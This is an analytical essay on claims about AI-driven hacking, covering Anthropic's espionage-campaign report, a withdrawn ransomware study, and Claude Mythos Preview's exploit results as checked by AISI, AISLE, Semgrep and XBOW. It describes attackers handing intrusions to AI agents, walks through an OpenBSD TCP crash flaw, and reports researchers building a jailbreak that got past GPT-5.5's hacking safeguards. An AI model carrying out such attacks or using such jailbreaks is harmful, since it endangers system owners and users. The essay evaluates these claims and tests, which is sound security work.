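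Google provides the best outside support, though only for the general pattern and not for this campaign. In November, Anthropic suggested that attackers were probably using other companies' models in similar ways, but acknowledged that it could see only its own. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in February, reported that attackers in the last quarter of 2025 were using AI to speed up reconnaissance, malware development and the deception of victims. Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, wrote in *New report on AI threats* that APT31, a China-linked group, was experimenting with AI agents to automate reconnaissance and run larger operations. By May, according to Scoop's *Google Threat Report Warns AI-Driven Cyber Operations Are Scaling*, Google had also linked suspected Chinese operations in Asia to agents that scouted networks and checked vulnerabilities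 at scale.

Google sells AI and security products, so it has a commercial interest here, but it was working from its own observations. Those observations make it more plausible that Chinese spies gave much of their scouting to an AI agent in September 2025. They provide little evidence about whether Claude could carry an intrusion through to stealing data, and none about Anthropic's 80–90% figure.

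Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reported that GTG-1002's way of working had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. Anthropic now called the 2025 campaign "suspected state-sponsored", which sounds weaker than its earlier "high confidence", but it may not have become less confident, because it used "suspected" for state-backed groups in general.

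The intrusions probably happened, given the sworn testimony, the private sharing of indicators and the similar activity that Google saw. The 80–90% figure is still Anthropic's own estimate of a quantity it never clearly defined. It is also unclear whether this was the first attack of its kind, because Anthropic could claim only that it was the first documented case, and other developers may have missed earlier ones or kept quiet about them.

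### A ransomware figure that nobody could support

In the same month as Anthropic's report, a much weaker claim about AI attacks was discredited. It appeared in the title of a working paper that Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues published in April 2025, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven*. Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Two of the four authors worked with MIT's Sloan School of Management and two at Safe Security, a cyber-risk company.

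The exact figure was 80.83%. Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, published on a security news site in September, that it came from 2,800 incidents in 2023 and 2024 and from "comprehensive, real-world data". He also wrote that attackers were using AI agents that could run a whole ransomware campaign on their own. That claim should have raised doubts, because in 2023 and 2024 testers were still struggling to get GPT-4 to crash small practice programs.

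Security researchers then read the paper's method and couldn't tell how it identified attacks as involving AI, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*, which adds that some of the malware projects mentioned had been inactive for years. Marcus Hutchins, another security researcher, mocked the methods, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. Beaumont, again a leading critic, said in remarks quoted in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* that incident response companies kept seeing attackers get in the same ways, such as through stolen passwords and unpatched devices. MIT Sloan withdrew the paper and gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title.

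Beaumont's evidence doesn't rule out that ransomware gangs used AI. A gang could get in with a stolen password and still have a chatbot write its ransom note. But the paper stated what share of attacks AI was driving without showing a sound way to measure it.

Beaumont could answer the ransomware paper with other people's records because it made a claim about thousands of attacks, many of which outside firms had investigated. He had no comparable records for GTG-1002, so he could point out that Anthropic's evidence was missing but couldn't show that its account was wrong. Even though the ransomware figure could be checked, it circulated with MIT's name on it for about seven months before the paper was withdrawn.

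Only Anthropic holds the evidence behind its report, but outsiders could check parts of the claim. Victims could confirm that someone broke into their networks. If Anthropic published technical indicators from the attacks, other security firms could look for the same attackers and test the link to China. Neither would establish how much of the work Claude did. The best record of that is in Anthropic's logs, so an outside auditor would need to see them, or at least a fair sample, along with the rules Anthropic used to count the work.

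Anthropic published indicators this time, in its September 2026 report, and security experts largely applauded, according to *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026). Microsoft had already described some of the same Russian group's methods in July, so readers no longer depended on Anthropic alone for that case. Anthropic still gave no overall figures for how much misuse it was detecting. David Agranovich, who works on security at Google, warned that companies would stop sharing such cases if nobody encouraged or required them to.

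## What Anthropic said about Claude Mythos Preview, and how people took it

On 7 April 2026, less than five months after its report on the spying campaign, Anthropic made a larger set of claims, this time about what a model could do in the company's own tests. It published three documents about Claude Mythos Preview: the public announcement *Project Glasswing* (2026), a technical post by Carlini and colleagues, and a system card. Readers tended to quote them interchangeably, although Anthropic was more careful in some than in others.

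In the public announcement, Anthropic stated as fact that the model had "already found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities". In the technical post, Carlini and colleagues wrote that they couldn't be certain these flaws were high or critical severity. The system card gives no count of flaws. *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a hostile blog post by flyingpenguin, points out that the word "thousands" appears only once in the card's 244 pages, about something else.

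### Old flaws and working attacks

The best-known example was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. When one computer sends data to another over TCP, the protocol behind most internet connections, the receiver reports which stretches of data have arrived. OpenBSD keeps a list of gaps, the stretches the receiver hasn't yet reported. Each new report can shrink or delete gaps, or add one at the end of the list. OpenBSD checked that the end of a reported stretch was plausible but didn't check the start.

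That mistake is usually harmless, but Mythos Preview found a second one that made it dangerous. If a single report deletes the only gap on the list and also adds a new one, OpenBSD tries to attach the new entry to one that no longer exists, and the machine crashes. This should be impossible, because the reported stretch would have to start at or before the start of the gap and also after the highest byte received so far. But TCP's position numbers are 32 bits long and wrap round to zero. OpenBSD compared two of them by subtracting one from the other and checking the sign of the result, which works only if they are less than 2³¹ apart. An attacker can make both comparisons come out true by setting the unchecked start about 2³¹ away.

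The flaw lets an outsider crash an OpenBSD machine repeatedly, but not take it over. Carlini and colleagues called it the most critical flaw the model found in OpenBSD in a thousand runs. Those runs cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, though nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it. OpenBSD's developers have fixed the flaw, so there is little doubt it was real.

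Some of the other showcased flaws were less serious. One was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Carlini and colleagues thought an attacker would struggle to build a working exploit from it. The model also found a way for software inside a virtual machine to write into the host computer's memory, but couldn't turn that into a working exploit.

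The most alarming claims were much harder for outsiders to check. Carlini and colleagues wrote that the model had found and exploited flaws in every major web browser. In one case, it chained four flaws to escape both the browser's sandbox, which limits what a web page can do, and the operating system's sandbox. In another, the researchers worked with the model to build a web page that would let an attacker write to the core of a visitor's operating system. None of the browser flaws had been fixed yet, so Anthropic published only hashes instead of details. It also reported that engineers with no security training had asked for an exploit in the evening and found a working one the next morning, but it did not say how often this happened.

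Carlini and colleagues wrote that every exploit in the post worked against "the fully hardened system, with all defenses enabled". They may have meant only the exploits for previously unknown flaws in that part of the post, because the claim isn't true of all the other exploits. The two Linux exploits they explained at greatest length need a permission that most hardened machines don't grant. Their Firefox exploits, which produced the most quoted number of the day, ran without the browser's process sandbox.

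### 181 exploits against two

Mythos Preview produced 181 working Firefox exploits, compared with two for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the test, in which researchers gave the model five attempts at each of 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147. The model had to turn a crash into control of Firefox's JavaScript engine, then use that control to read a secret and copy it elsewhere. Mythos Preview succeeded in 181 of the 250 attempts, about 72%, and gained partial control in 29 more.

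Almost all of the 181 successes used the same two bugs, which Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, had already fixed in the next version. Even *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, a careful and sceptical essay by Schneier and David Lie, mistakenly described the model turning flaws "it found" in Firefox into 181 usable attacks. Opus 4.6 had found the flaws, and the 181 were successful attempts at the same exercise.

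The test is more convincing as a comparison between models. When the researchers removed the two most-used bugs and reran the test, Mythos Preview still beat its predecessors. It used four bugs to run its own code, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not reliably.

Mythos Preview also did much better than older models in Anthropic's crash test on about a thousand open-source projects. The researchers ran each model once at each of roughly 7,000 entry points into the code. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each got past the two mildest grades of crash only once. Mythos Preview took complete control of ten programs, all with the latest fixes installed, which is a low rate, but the older models took control of none.

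A month earlier, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was much better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, and its success rate at building exploits unaided was close to zero. The best evidence of a jump in April was therefore about exploiting flaws, while the claim of "thousands" was about finding them. In May, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview's skill at building complete attacks had worried Anthropic most.

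### Project Glasswing

Because of these results, Anthropic did not put the model on sale. It noted in the system card that its safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require this. Instead, it gave the model, for security work only, to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. This programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let them find and fix flaws before other people had equally capable models.

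Besides the usage credits, Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security organisations and promised a public report within 90 days. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. The programme therefore also introduced large companies to a product, though that doesn't rule out a real security purpose.

Anthropic expected hacking abilities like Claude Mythos Preview's to spread before long, perhaps to people who would not use them safely, and warned that the effects on economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". Carlini and colleagues expected a difficult transition in which attackers might have the advantage, after which defenders would benefit more from the technology. Neither statement gave dates or specified how much harm would count as severe.

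### What 198 reports can support

The "thousands" of serious flaws were an extrapolation. Anthropic had hired security contractors to check reports before it sent them to maintainers, and by the launch the contractors had reviewed 198. Their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of these and were within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues reasoned that if the remaining findings held up as well, the model had found over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more of high severity.

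Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected that such a large claim relied on "just 198 manual reviews". The number of reviews is the smaller problem. If the 198 reports were a random sample, the standard error of the 89% would be √(0.89 × 0.11 ÷ 198), or about 2.2 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, which reaches 1.96 standard errors to either side, would run from roughly 85% to 93%, and an error of four points would be too small to reduce thousands of flaws to hundreds.

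But Anthropic sent its contractors the most severe findings first, after a copy of the model had discarded reports it judged mistaken or trivial, so the 89% describes the top of the list rather than a random sample. The model may have been more accurate there than elsewhere, if the worst flaws also left the clearest evidence, or less accurate, because the highest ratings are more likely to be too high.

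The 198 reports may not be independent evidence, either. If many came from the same few projects, one misjudgement could affect all of them. Carlini and colleagues also didn't say whether the contractors saw the model's rating before choosing their own. If they did, it could have influenced their choice.

Reviewers' agreement on a flaw's severity doesn't show whether an attacker could use it. When they rate a flaw as critical, they are judging how bad the result could be, usually without building the attack. Someone reading the code could have thought the FreeBSD flaw was harmless. The Linux flaws looked open to remote attack, but the model couldn't exploit them remotely.

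The 89% figure also doesn't show how many of the thousands were duplicates. Giving each copy of the model a different file makes duplicates less likely, but the same mistake can appear in several files, and other people may already have reported it. Nobody could confirm the total from the hashes, because Anthropic published only a little over a dozen.

In April, it was fair to say that Anthropic had a long list of probable flaws, that the few experts who had checked the top of the list mostly agreed with the model's assessments, and that nobody outside the company could say how many of the rest mattered. The contractors' later work was better evidence that most findings were real. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* reported that by 22 May outside firms had confirmed 1,726 of the 1,900 candidates they had reviewed, and that another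 21,119 were still awaiting review.

### The doubters

In remarks posted by the AI Now Institute, Heidy Khlaaf, its chief AI scientist and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, pointed out that Anthropic hadn't provided a comparison with existing automated security tools or a false-positive rate, meaning how often the model reported flaws that weren't there. She thought withholding the model suited Anthropic's "safety first" image while making it harder for experts to validate the claims.

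Carlini and colleagues had partly answered the second point. For flaws that corrupt memory, a standard tool detects the faulty memory access when the program runs, and they had not yet seen a false alarm among the FFmpeg findings. They acknowledged that they had no such check for logic flaws, such as a login page that lets in the wrong person. They had no real answer to the first point. Years of fuzzing had missed the FFmpeg flaw, but one such flaw is little evidence of what older tools would find across many projects for the same money.

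Schneier, one of the best-known writers on computer security, criticized the announcement but largely accepted the danger. Six days after the launch, in *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, he called the announcement "very much a PR play" and complained that reporters were repeating Anthropic's talking points. He doubted that Mythos Preview was an exceptional advance. But he accepted that the new models could write effective exploits without human help, and wrote that everyone who was panicking was "correct about the problem", if not about the timing.

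In the later essay with Lie, Schneier compared the announcement to a highlight reel from a film that nobody had been allowed to watch. They called the 89% agreement "impressive, but incomplete", because other researchers had found that models which catch nearly every real bug also report plausible bugs in correct code. They also worried about industrial controls, medical devices and other software unlike the popular open-source projects on which models train. Mythos Preview alone might do badly there, but an attacker who knew the field could make up for that, and Glasswing's 50 or so organisations couldn't cover every field. They wanted independent audits and a requirement to publish overall performance figures. Schneier was blunter in an interview for The Tech Report's *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”*, where he said the evidence so far was that Mythos "might not be" a step change.

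In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, Marcus objected that the test had sandboxing turned off, that freely available models could do a fair amount of the same work, and that the model was only incrementally better than other recent ones. "To a certain degree, I feel that we were played," he wrote. He was right that the sandbox was off in the Firefox test, as Anthropic had disclosed in a footnote. That objection doesn't apply to the browser attacks that Anthropic said had escaped the sandbox, although outsiders couldn't examine those.

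The strength of the third objection depends on the test. Newport, a computer scientist and author, gave a more detailed version of it. He noted that Anthropic had said almost the same thing about Opus 4.6, which it credited with finding over 500 previously unknown flaws, some of them decades old. On CyberGym, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, a gain that Newport called solid incremental progress. He concluded that people should "almost entirely discount" AI companies' claims until someone independent had verified them.

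The 500 flaws are a good reason to doubt that the ability to find old bugs was new. The CyberGym comparison is less convincing. The rise from 66.6% to 83.1% cut failures by about half on a nearly saturated test, and a model could improve modestly at triggering flaws that someone has already described while improving greatly at building exploits. Newport didn't discuss the crash test, in which the gap between the models was much wider. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argued that the benchmarks the doubters cited didn't measure the ability to find and exploit zero-days.

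LeCun, who had left Meta by then, was the bluntest. "Mythos drama = BS from self-delusion," he wrote on X, in a post quoted by Telecomlive. He was replying to AISLE, which had run an experiment in which small models recognised some of Anthropic's showcased flaws when shown the vulnerable code. AISLE had its own bug-finding system to promote. Schneier cited the same experiment in both of his posts, and Marcus's point about freely available models seems to come from it too. Newport counted it twice, crediting both the researcher Stanislav Fort and the AI company Hugging Face, but a commenter pointed out that Hugging Face's chief executive had only been quoting the experiment Fort did with AISLE. The doubters' agreement therefore looked like more independent evidence than it was.

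Others suspected a different motive for the restricted release. *Anthropic caused panic that Mythos will expose cybersecurity weak spots* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the investor Marc Andreessen wondered whether Anthropic simply lacked the computing power to serve everyone. This was plausible, because Anthropic had been having frequent outages and was limiting use at busy times. Anthropic could have had both this reason and the security concern, and a shortage of computing power has no bearing on whether the exploits worked.

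### The alarmed

Thomas Friedman paused his writing about the war with Iran to write a *New York Times* column about the model, headlined "Anthropic's Restraint Is a Terrifying Warning Sign". He wrote that if bad actors got hold of the tool, they "could hack pretty much every major software system in the world", a passage quoted in NextDraft's *Restraint Constraint*. He expected that if the model became widely available, every criminal and terrorist group would be able to attack major infrastructure, which only intelligence agencies and private experts could do before. According to a summary of the column, he also rejected the idea of a publicity stunt and reported that technology companies had spoken privately to Trump administration officials about the risks.

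Friedman treated the decision to withhold the model as evidence of its power. The decision is some evidence, since Anthropic gave up sales, but a company that expects publicity or lacks computing power gives up less by withholding a model. Friedman also went beyond what Anthropic had written when he moved from flaws in "every major" system to the ability to hack any such system. A flaw in an operating system may only let an attacker crash it, or gain full control after getting in some other way.

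Other commentators accepted the warning too. A column carried by ArcaMax admitted that talk of imminent disaster sounded overblown but insisted that it wasn't. Anthropic's Graham described the model as "extremely autonomous", with the skills of an advanced security researcher, in Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Three weeks later, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) still called it "that powerful — and that dangerous". *The Economist* was more measured in *Mythical monster* (2026), recalling that Amodei had also urged caution over GPT-2, which turned out to be harmless enough, but it thought he might be right this time.

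Officials and banks also took the announcement seriously. It unsettled Wall Street and led to an emergency meeting at the US Federal Reserve, according to The Times of India. Scientific American (2026) reported that the financial industry and regulators were still dealing with the effects more than a week after the launch. Anthropic had been discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with the US government. In *Anthropic's new Mythos model*, Ingram reported that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought people were lucky that a company like Anthropic had built such a model first, and wished the government weren't trying to destroy the company.

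These reactions could count as evidence if the people reacting had seen more than the public. Some probably had, since JPMorgan Chase was a Glasswing partner. But it would be sensible for a regulator to call a meeting even if it thought the claims had only a modest chance of being right.

### A claim that its author withdrew

Rob Wiblin, host of *The 80,000 Hours Podcast*, went further than most when he described Mythos as "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth" in an explainer video a few days after the launch. *Against credulous AI hype*, a reply to the video, accused him of substituting hype for analysis. It also argued that better tools for finding flaws should make it easier for people to keep new models under control.

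Wiblin returned to the subject in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, after Mozilla had published its bug-fix figures for April. He put the chance that they had been overstated at 50/50 and wrote that he wished he hadn't used the line. He explained that he had arrived at it because Mythos could apparently find serious zero-days in all the main browsers and operating systems, which seemed comparable to what the best state hacking groups can do. Those groups can get into any ordinary person's or company's devices if they try hard enough, so Mythos could probably do the same, given enough time, computing power and help from Anthropic's staff.

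He now saw several problems with this. Only the best state-backed attackers have shown that they can break into iPhones remotely, and doing so has become harder, so "almost any computer" might be wrong for that reason alone. Anthropic hadn't published enough to show that the model could get into fully updated Windows, Mac and Linux machines. And a model might find major flaws in all of these systems without being able to combine enough of those flaws to get in.

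The last problem could be seen on launch day, because Carlini and colleagues had reported that the model failed to attack Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, remotely. Wiblin's original claim depended on the model being about as good at breaking into systems as it was at finding flaws.

Wiblin still concluded that AI had become a huge matter for computer security and needed a major response. He argued that the size of the jump from earlier models hardly affects this conclusion. If cheaper models could already find the same flaws, as AISLE suggested, then more people had the ability and there was more reason to worry. This is a good answer to doubters who thought that AISLE's result made the danger smaller, but it doesn't support the claim that Mythos Preview itself was a great leap in finding flaws.

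He also expected the truth to come out, because Anthropic had promised to publish each hashed report within 135 days of telling the software's maker, and would lose credibility if it couldn't produce them. He gave some weight to the behaviour of companies and governments that had seen more than he had, but allowed that they might be keeping quiet because of non-disclosure agreements or to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

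### What security staff worried about

People who work in security were often less surprised than officials and columnists. Rich Mogull, quoted by Tsai in *Mythos and Glasswing*, wrote that the announcements shocked many people but that those working in AI security had seen them as inevitable, though he still thought they were "very big deals". The people Newport met who had been frightened by Friedman's column tended to believe that AI had only just learned to find and exploit flaws, when researchers had been worrying about this for years.

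The two groups also tended to ask different questions. Much of the public argument was about whether the model could break into everything and who should have it. David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that finding flaws had never been the difficulty: "We actually have a pile of them that we just don't fix." He cited Anthropic's statement that over 99% of its findings had no fix yet. That figure was weaker support than he suggested, because it partly reflected how new the findings were and how slowly Anthropic was releasing them to maintainers. He also said that attackers can still trick an employee into letting them in, which requires no software flaw.

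Zach Lewis, who runs information security at a health sciences university in St. Louis, was more worried. He expected people with no coding background to have an agent do the work for them. He still gave the familiar advice to install existing fixes and limit what each employee's account can do.

A reader who works on detecting and responding to attacks made a similar point under Wiblin's article. The reader wrote that the model could cause serious trouble even if it couldn't break into every system, because automating even part of an attack leaves defenders less time to notice and stop it, and that understaffed teams that already receive too many alerts would suffer first. Lindner doubted that restricting the model would give such teams much more time. He expected China to have its own version in five or six months, and an open-source one to follow within a year or two.

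## What outside tests of Mythos Preview found

AISI published its first results on Mythos Preview later in April. The model succeeded 73% of the time on AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. That figure is an average over five runs of up to 50 million tokens.

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. Across all ten, it averaged 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone had already given it a way in. It failed on Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary computer network leading to the equipment, so AISI couldn't tell how it would have handled the industrial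 part.

AISI called the model a step up in a field that was already improving quickly. This was good independent evidence for Anthropic's claim about the model's ability, at least against targets with nobody defending them. It was weaker evidence of a great leap, because Opus 4.6 had already been getting halfway through the same network.

### GPT-5.5 and a newer checkpoint

On 30 April, AISI reported that OpenAI's new model, GPT-5.5, was about as good as Mythos Preview at cyber attacks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 71.4% of attempts at the expert tasks and Mythos Preview in 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. The older GPT-5.4 had scored 52.4%. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, and both models completed about 22 of its steps on average.

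AISI had earlier given Mythos Preview 73%, but the later comparison gave it 68.6%. Neither The Decoder nor AISI's next post on the subject explains the change. The difference may amount to very few attempts. Every percentage in the later comparison matches a whole number of successes out of 105, which would fit 21 tasks tried five times each. If that is how AISI ran the test, GPT-5.5 had 75 successes and Mythos Preview had 72, and the earlier 73% would equal 77 successes.

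Anyone could pay to use GPT-5.5, while Anthropic was still limiting Mythos Preview to selected organisations. OpenAI's safeguards were supposed to block malicious requests, but AISI's researchers developed a jailbreak in six hours. This way of prompting the model got past the safeguards on every malicious hacking request they tried. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version worked.

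Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected. Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, linked to AISI's results and to an analysis of a smaller, cheaper model that he described as "also just as good" with more help from the person prompting it. His title goes beyond AISI's evidence, because AISI had tested whether models could break into prepared systems, which includes finding a way in, but not whether they could find unknown flaws in real software's source code. The analysis of the smaller model came from AISLE, the company behind the experiment that other doubters had cited in April. Schneier reportedly advises AISLE, but his post didn't mention this role.

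Later in May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for the newer, stronger checkpoint of Mythos Preview. The checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. The same post reports that GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, one more than in the April report, but doesn't explain the change.

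Ten attempts per model are too few to distinguish 6 successes from 3 with much confidence. If nine successes were spread at random over twenty attempts, ten by each model, a given model would get six or more of them almost one time in five. This applies to the newer checkpoint's comparisons with both the earlier checkpoint and GPT-5.5. The three successes on Cooling Tower make luck a less likely explanation.

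Epoch AI later sorted the published scores by checkpoint. It found that the early version of Mythos Preview had been very close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability, and that Glasswing partners had received the stronger version on 7 April. AISI's first results therefore understated the hacking ability of the model Anthropic had announced. People who used those results to argue that GPT-5.5 had caught up quoted them correctly but were comparing GPT-5.5 with the early version, which the partners weren't using.

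AISI's shorter tasks could no longer separate the two models either. Six of them would take a human expert eight hours or more. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. Without the limit, GPT-5.5 solved the sixth every time too. AISI uses these tasks to estimate how quickly models are improving, and it keeps the low limit partly because success rates are too high without it to estimate improvement.

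### Whether smaller models could find the same flaws

AISLE published its experiment within two days of Anthropic's announcement. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort showed eight small or cheap models the function that contains the FreeBSD flaw. He told them that it handled network data whose length the sender controlled, then asked for an assessment in a single message, with no tools. All eight found the overflow. The smallest model cost $0.11 per million tokens, while Anthropic planned to charge $25 per million input tokens for Mythos Preview.

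The OpenBSD flaw, which combines a missing check with position numbers that wrap round, was much harder. Only one of the eight models, GPT-OSS-120b, worked out the whole chain, and Kimi K2 worked out part of it. Qwen3 32B, which had rated the FreeBSD flaw correctly, described the OpenBSD code as "robust to such scenarios". The models got these results even though AISLE's prompt told them to consider what happens when the position numbers wrap round, the least obvious step.

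Fort also told the models which defences FreeBSD lacked and asked how they would attack it. They described the right general technique. He pointed out that the attack needed over 1,000 bytes and the overflow gave them about 304. None suggested splitting the attack across several requests, as Mythos Preview had done. DeepSeek R1 suggested a shorter attack that would first gain full control of the machine and then do the remaining work from an ordinary program. That might work, but Fort didn't try it. He acknowledged that the experiments didn't show that these models could find and exploit the flaw by themselves.

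A reader, Chase Brower, then gave one of the models the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a vulnerability. Fort repeated the test with six models, running each three times on each version. They reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty code, but also in 12 of the 18 on the repaired code. So these models were only 1.5 times as likely to report a flaw in the faulty code as in the repaired code. Several models wrongly claimed that the repair could be bypassed with a negative length, which FreeBSD's code doesn't allow. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time.

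This is a serious problem for AISLE's argument that "a thousand adequate detectives" searching everywhere will find more than one brilliant one, because someone has to read everything they report. False alarms should be less common on ordinary code than on the repaired function, which is unusually hard to judge because it closely resembles code with a real flaw. But even one false alarm in 20 functions would produce 500 for every 10,000 functions scanned. Fort agreed that the system around the model, of the kind AISLE sells, has to catch such errors, and concluded that a company's advantage comes from "the system, not the model".

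AISLE's earlier record is better evidence for its case than the experiment. By April, it had used a range of models to find more than 180 flaws that outsiders had confirmed, including all 12 fixed in one security release of OpenSSL, software that encrypts much of the internet's traffic. Some of the OpenSSL flaws it found were over 25 years old. AISLE had been finding old bugs in well-studied code since mid-2025, so Mythos Preview can't have been necessary for that. It is harder to tell from outside how much of the work AISLE's engineers had to do.

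Ten days after the announcement, Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reported a harder version of the experiment. Semgrep, which sells tools for scanning code, gave five models the whole file that contained each flaw and asked them to find the vulnerability. Each model had eight tries, and none gave a fully correct answer for either flaw:

| Model | OpenBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, flawed function only |
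|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Missed in all 8 | Named the right function in 7, but after a different finding | Right function and part of the mechanism in all 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | Named the right function in 2, but as a lesser finding | Right function and part of the mechanism in 2 | Right function and part of the mechanism in all 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No correct answer | Missed in all 8 | Right function in all 8, without the mechanism |
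| Qwen 3.6-plus | Named the right function in all 8, but as the main finding in only 1 | Named the right function in 1, as a lesser finding | Right function in 7, with part of the mechanism in 6 |

The fifth model, DeepSeek R1, did worst on FreeBSD. On the OpenBSD function, it once identified every part of the flaw but then concluded that the code was safe.

Narrowing the search from a file to a function clearly helped a lot, and AISLE had done that narrowing for its models. But Semgrep overstated its result when it wrote that none of the models could find the flaws without "extremely revealing hints". Two models described the FreeBSD flaw reasonably well every time they saw the function, and GPT-5.4 sometimes did so from the whole file. Semgrep also had no access to Mythos Preview's runs under the same conditions, so it couldn't say how often that model would have succeeded in eight tries.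 Anthropic had found the OpenBSD flaw in a thousand runs, though it spread them over many files. A model that finds a flaw in one run in 50 would miss it in all eight tries about 85% of the time, but would almost certainly find it at least once in 300.

The same models performed better in other set-ups. In Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models*, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 reproduced the FreeBSD flaw, and Opus 4.6 also reproduced the OpenBSD flaw that it had missed eight times in Semgrep's test. Both models only partly reproduced flaws in FFmpeg and in wolfSSL, an encryption library. Scanning a file cost less than $30. AISLE then built a simple scanner that searches code without being told which function to check. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that the scanner repeatedly detected the FreeBSD flaw, even with the smallest model, but produced only "bug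 candidates" in OpenBSD.

Cheap models with a suitable scaffold could therefore find the FreeBSD flaw, and at least one older frontier model could find the OpenBSD flaw. But all of these testers knew there was a flaw to find, and most knew which file it was in. That makes it much easier to tell when a scaffold is working. Anthropic's researchers had to search whole projects and sort real flaws from false alarms without knowing the answer.

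Mythos Preview did worse than some other models at finding one common kind of flaw in web applications. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* covers flaws that let a user open someone else's records by changing an identifier in a request. Mythos ranked in the upper half for precision (the share of its reports that were right) but 15th out of 17 for recall (the share of the known flaws that it found). An open model costing $4.29 a run did better on both. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Semgrep used a language model to grade Mythos and exact matching for the others, and it ran Mythos inside an Anthropic product that looks for many kinds of flaw at once. Still, it suggests that results from operating systems and browsers may not apply to all software.

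### XBOW's test on web applications

Anthropic invited the security company XBOW to test Mythos Preview before the announcement, so XBOW could compare it directly with other models. XBOW sells penetration tests, in which testers attack a client's system with permission. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) describes a benchmark made of open-source web applications, each frozen at a version with a known flaw. A model passes only if it finds the flaw and successfully exploits it within 80 actions, such as running a script.

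Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when the models could also read the application's source code. The resulting increase in flaws found depends on how many Opus 4.6 already caught. With 42% fewer misses, a model that found 70% of flaws would then find about 83%, while one that found 90% would find about 94%.

Ziegler found that Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 was "less pronounced" when he counted actions. It looked much larger when he counted the tokens each model wrote and plotted the odds of success, meaning successes divided by failures. Counting tokens is reasonable, because one model may do in a single long script what another does in five short ones. But plotting odds makes differences between high success rates look larger. For example, a rise from 90% to 95% more than doubles the odds, from 9 to 19.

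XBOW then removed access to the running website, so the models had only the source code. Every model did worse, but Mythos Preview's performance fell less than the others', and its lead over GPT-5.5 was large. Ziegler concluded that reading code was Mythos Preview's greatest strength. Outside the web tests, XBOW's experts also used it to look for bugs in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, and found more real bugs with fewer false alarms than they had with earlier models.

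Mythos Preview's judgement was less impressive. It tended to overstate the practical importance of its findings. XBOW also tested whether models could judge if particular scripts were safe to run against a client's site, using borderline cases its staff had labelled by hand. Mythos Preview agreed with the staff 77.8% of the time, compared with 81.2% for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview often followed the exact wording of a rule but missed its purpose.

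Mythos Preview was also expensive. When Ziegler gave each model the same budget, it was not the best on XBOW's benchmarks, and he thought the better choice would often be to let GPT-5.5 run for longer. This matters to anyone deciding which model to buy, but less to an attacker who needs an exploit that the cheaper model can't produce at any price. XBOW also has a commercial interest in Ziegler's finding that models need access to a live site inside a well-designed system, because it supports the case for the service XBOW sells.

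### How far each model got with a known browser flaw

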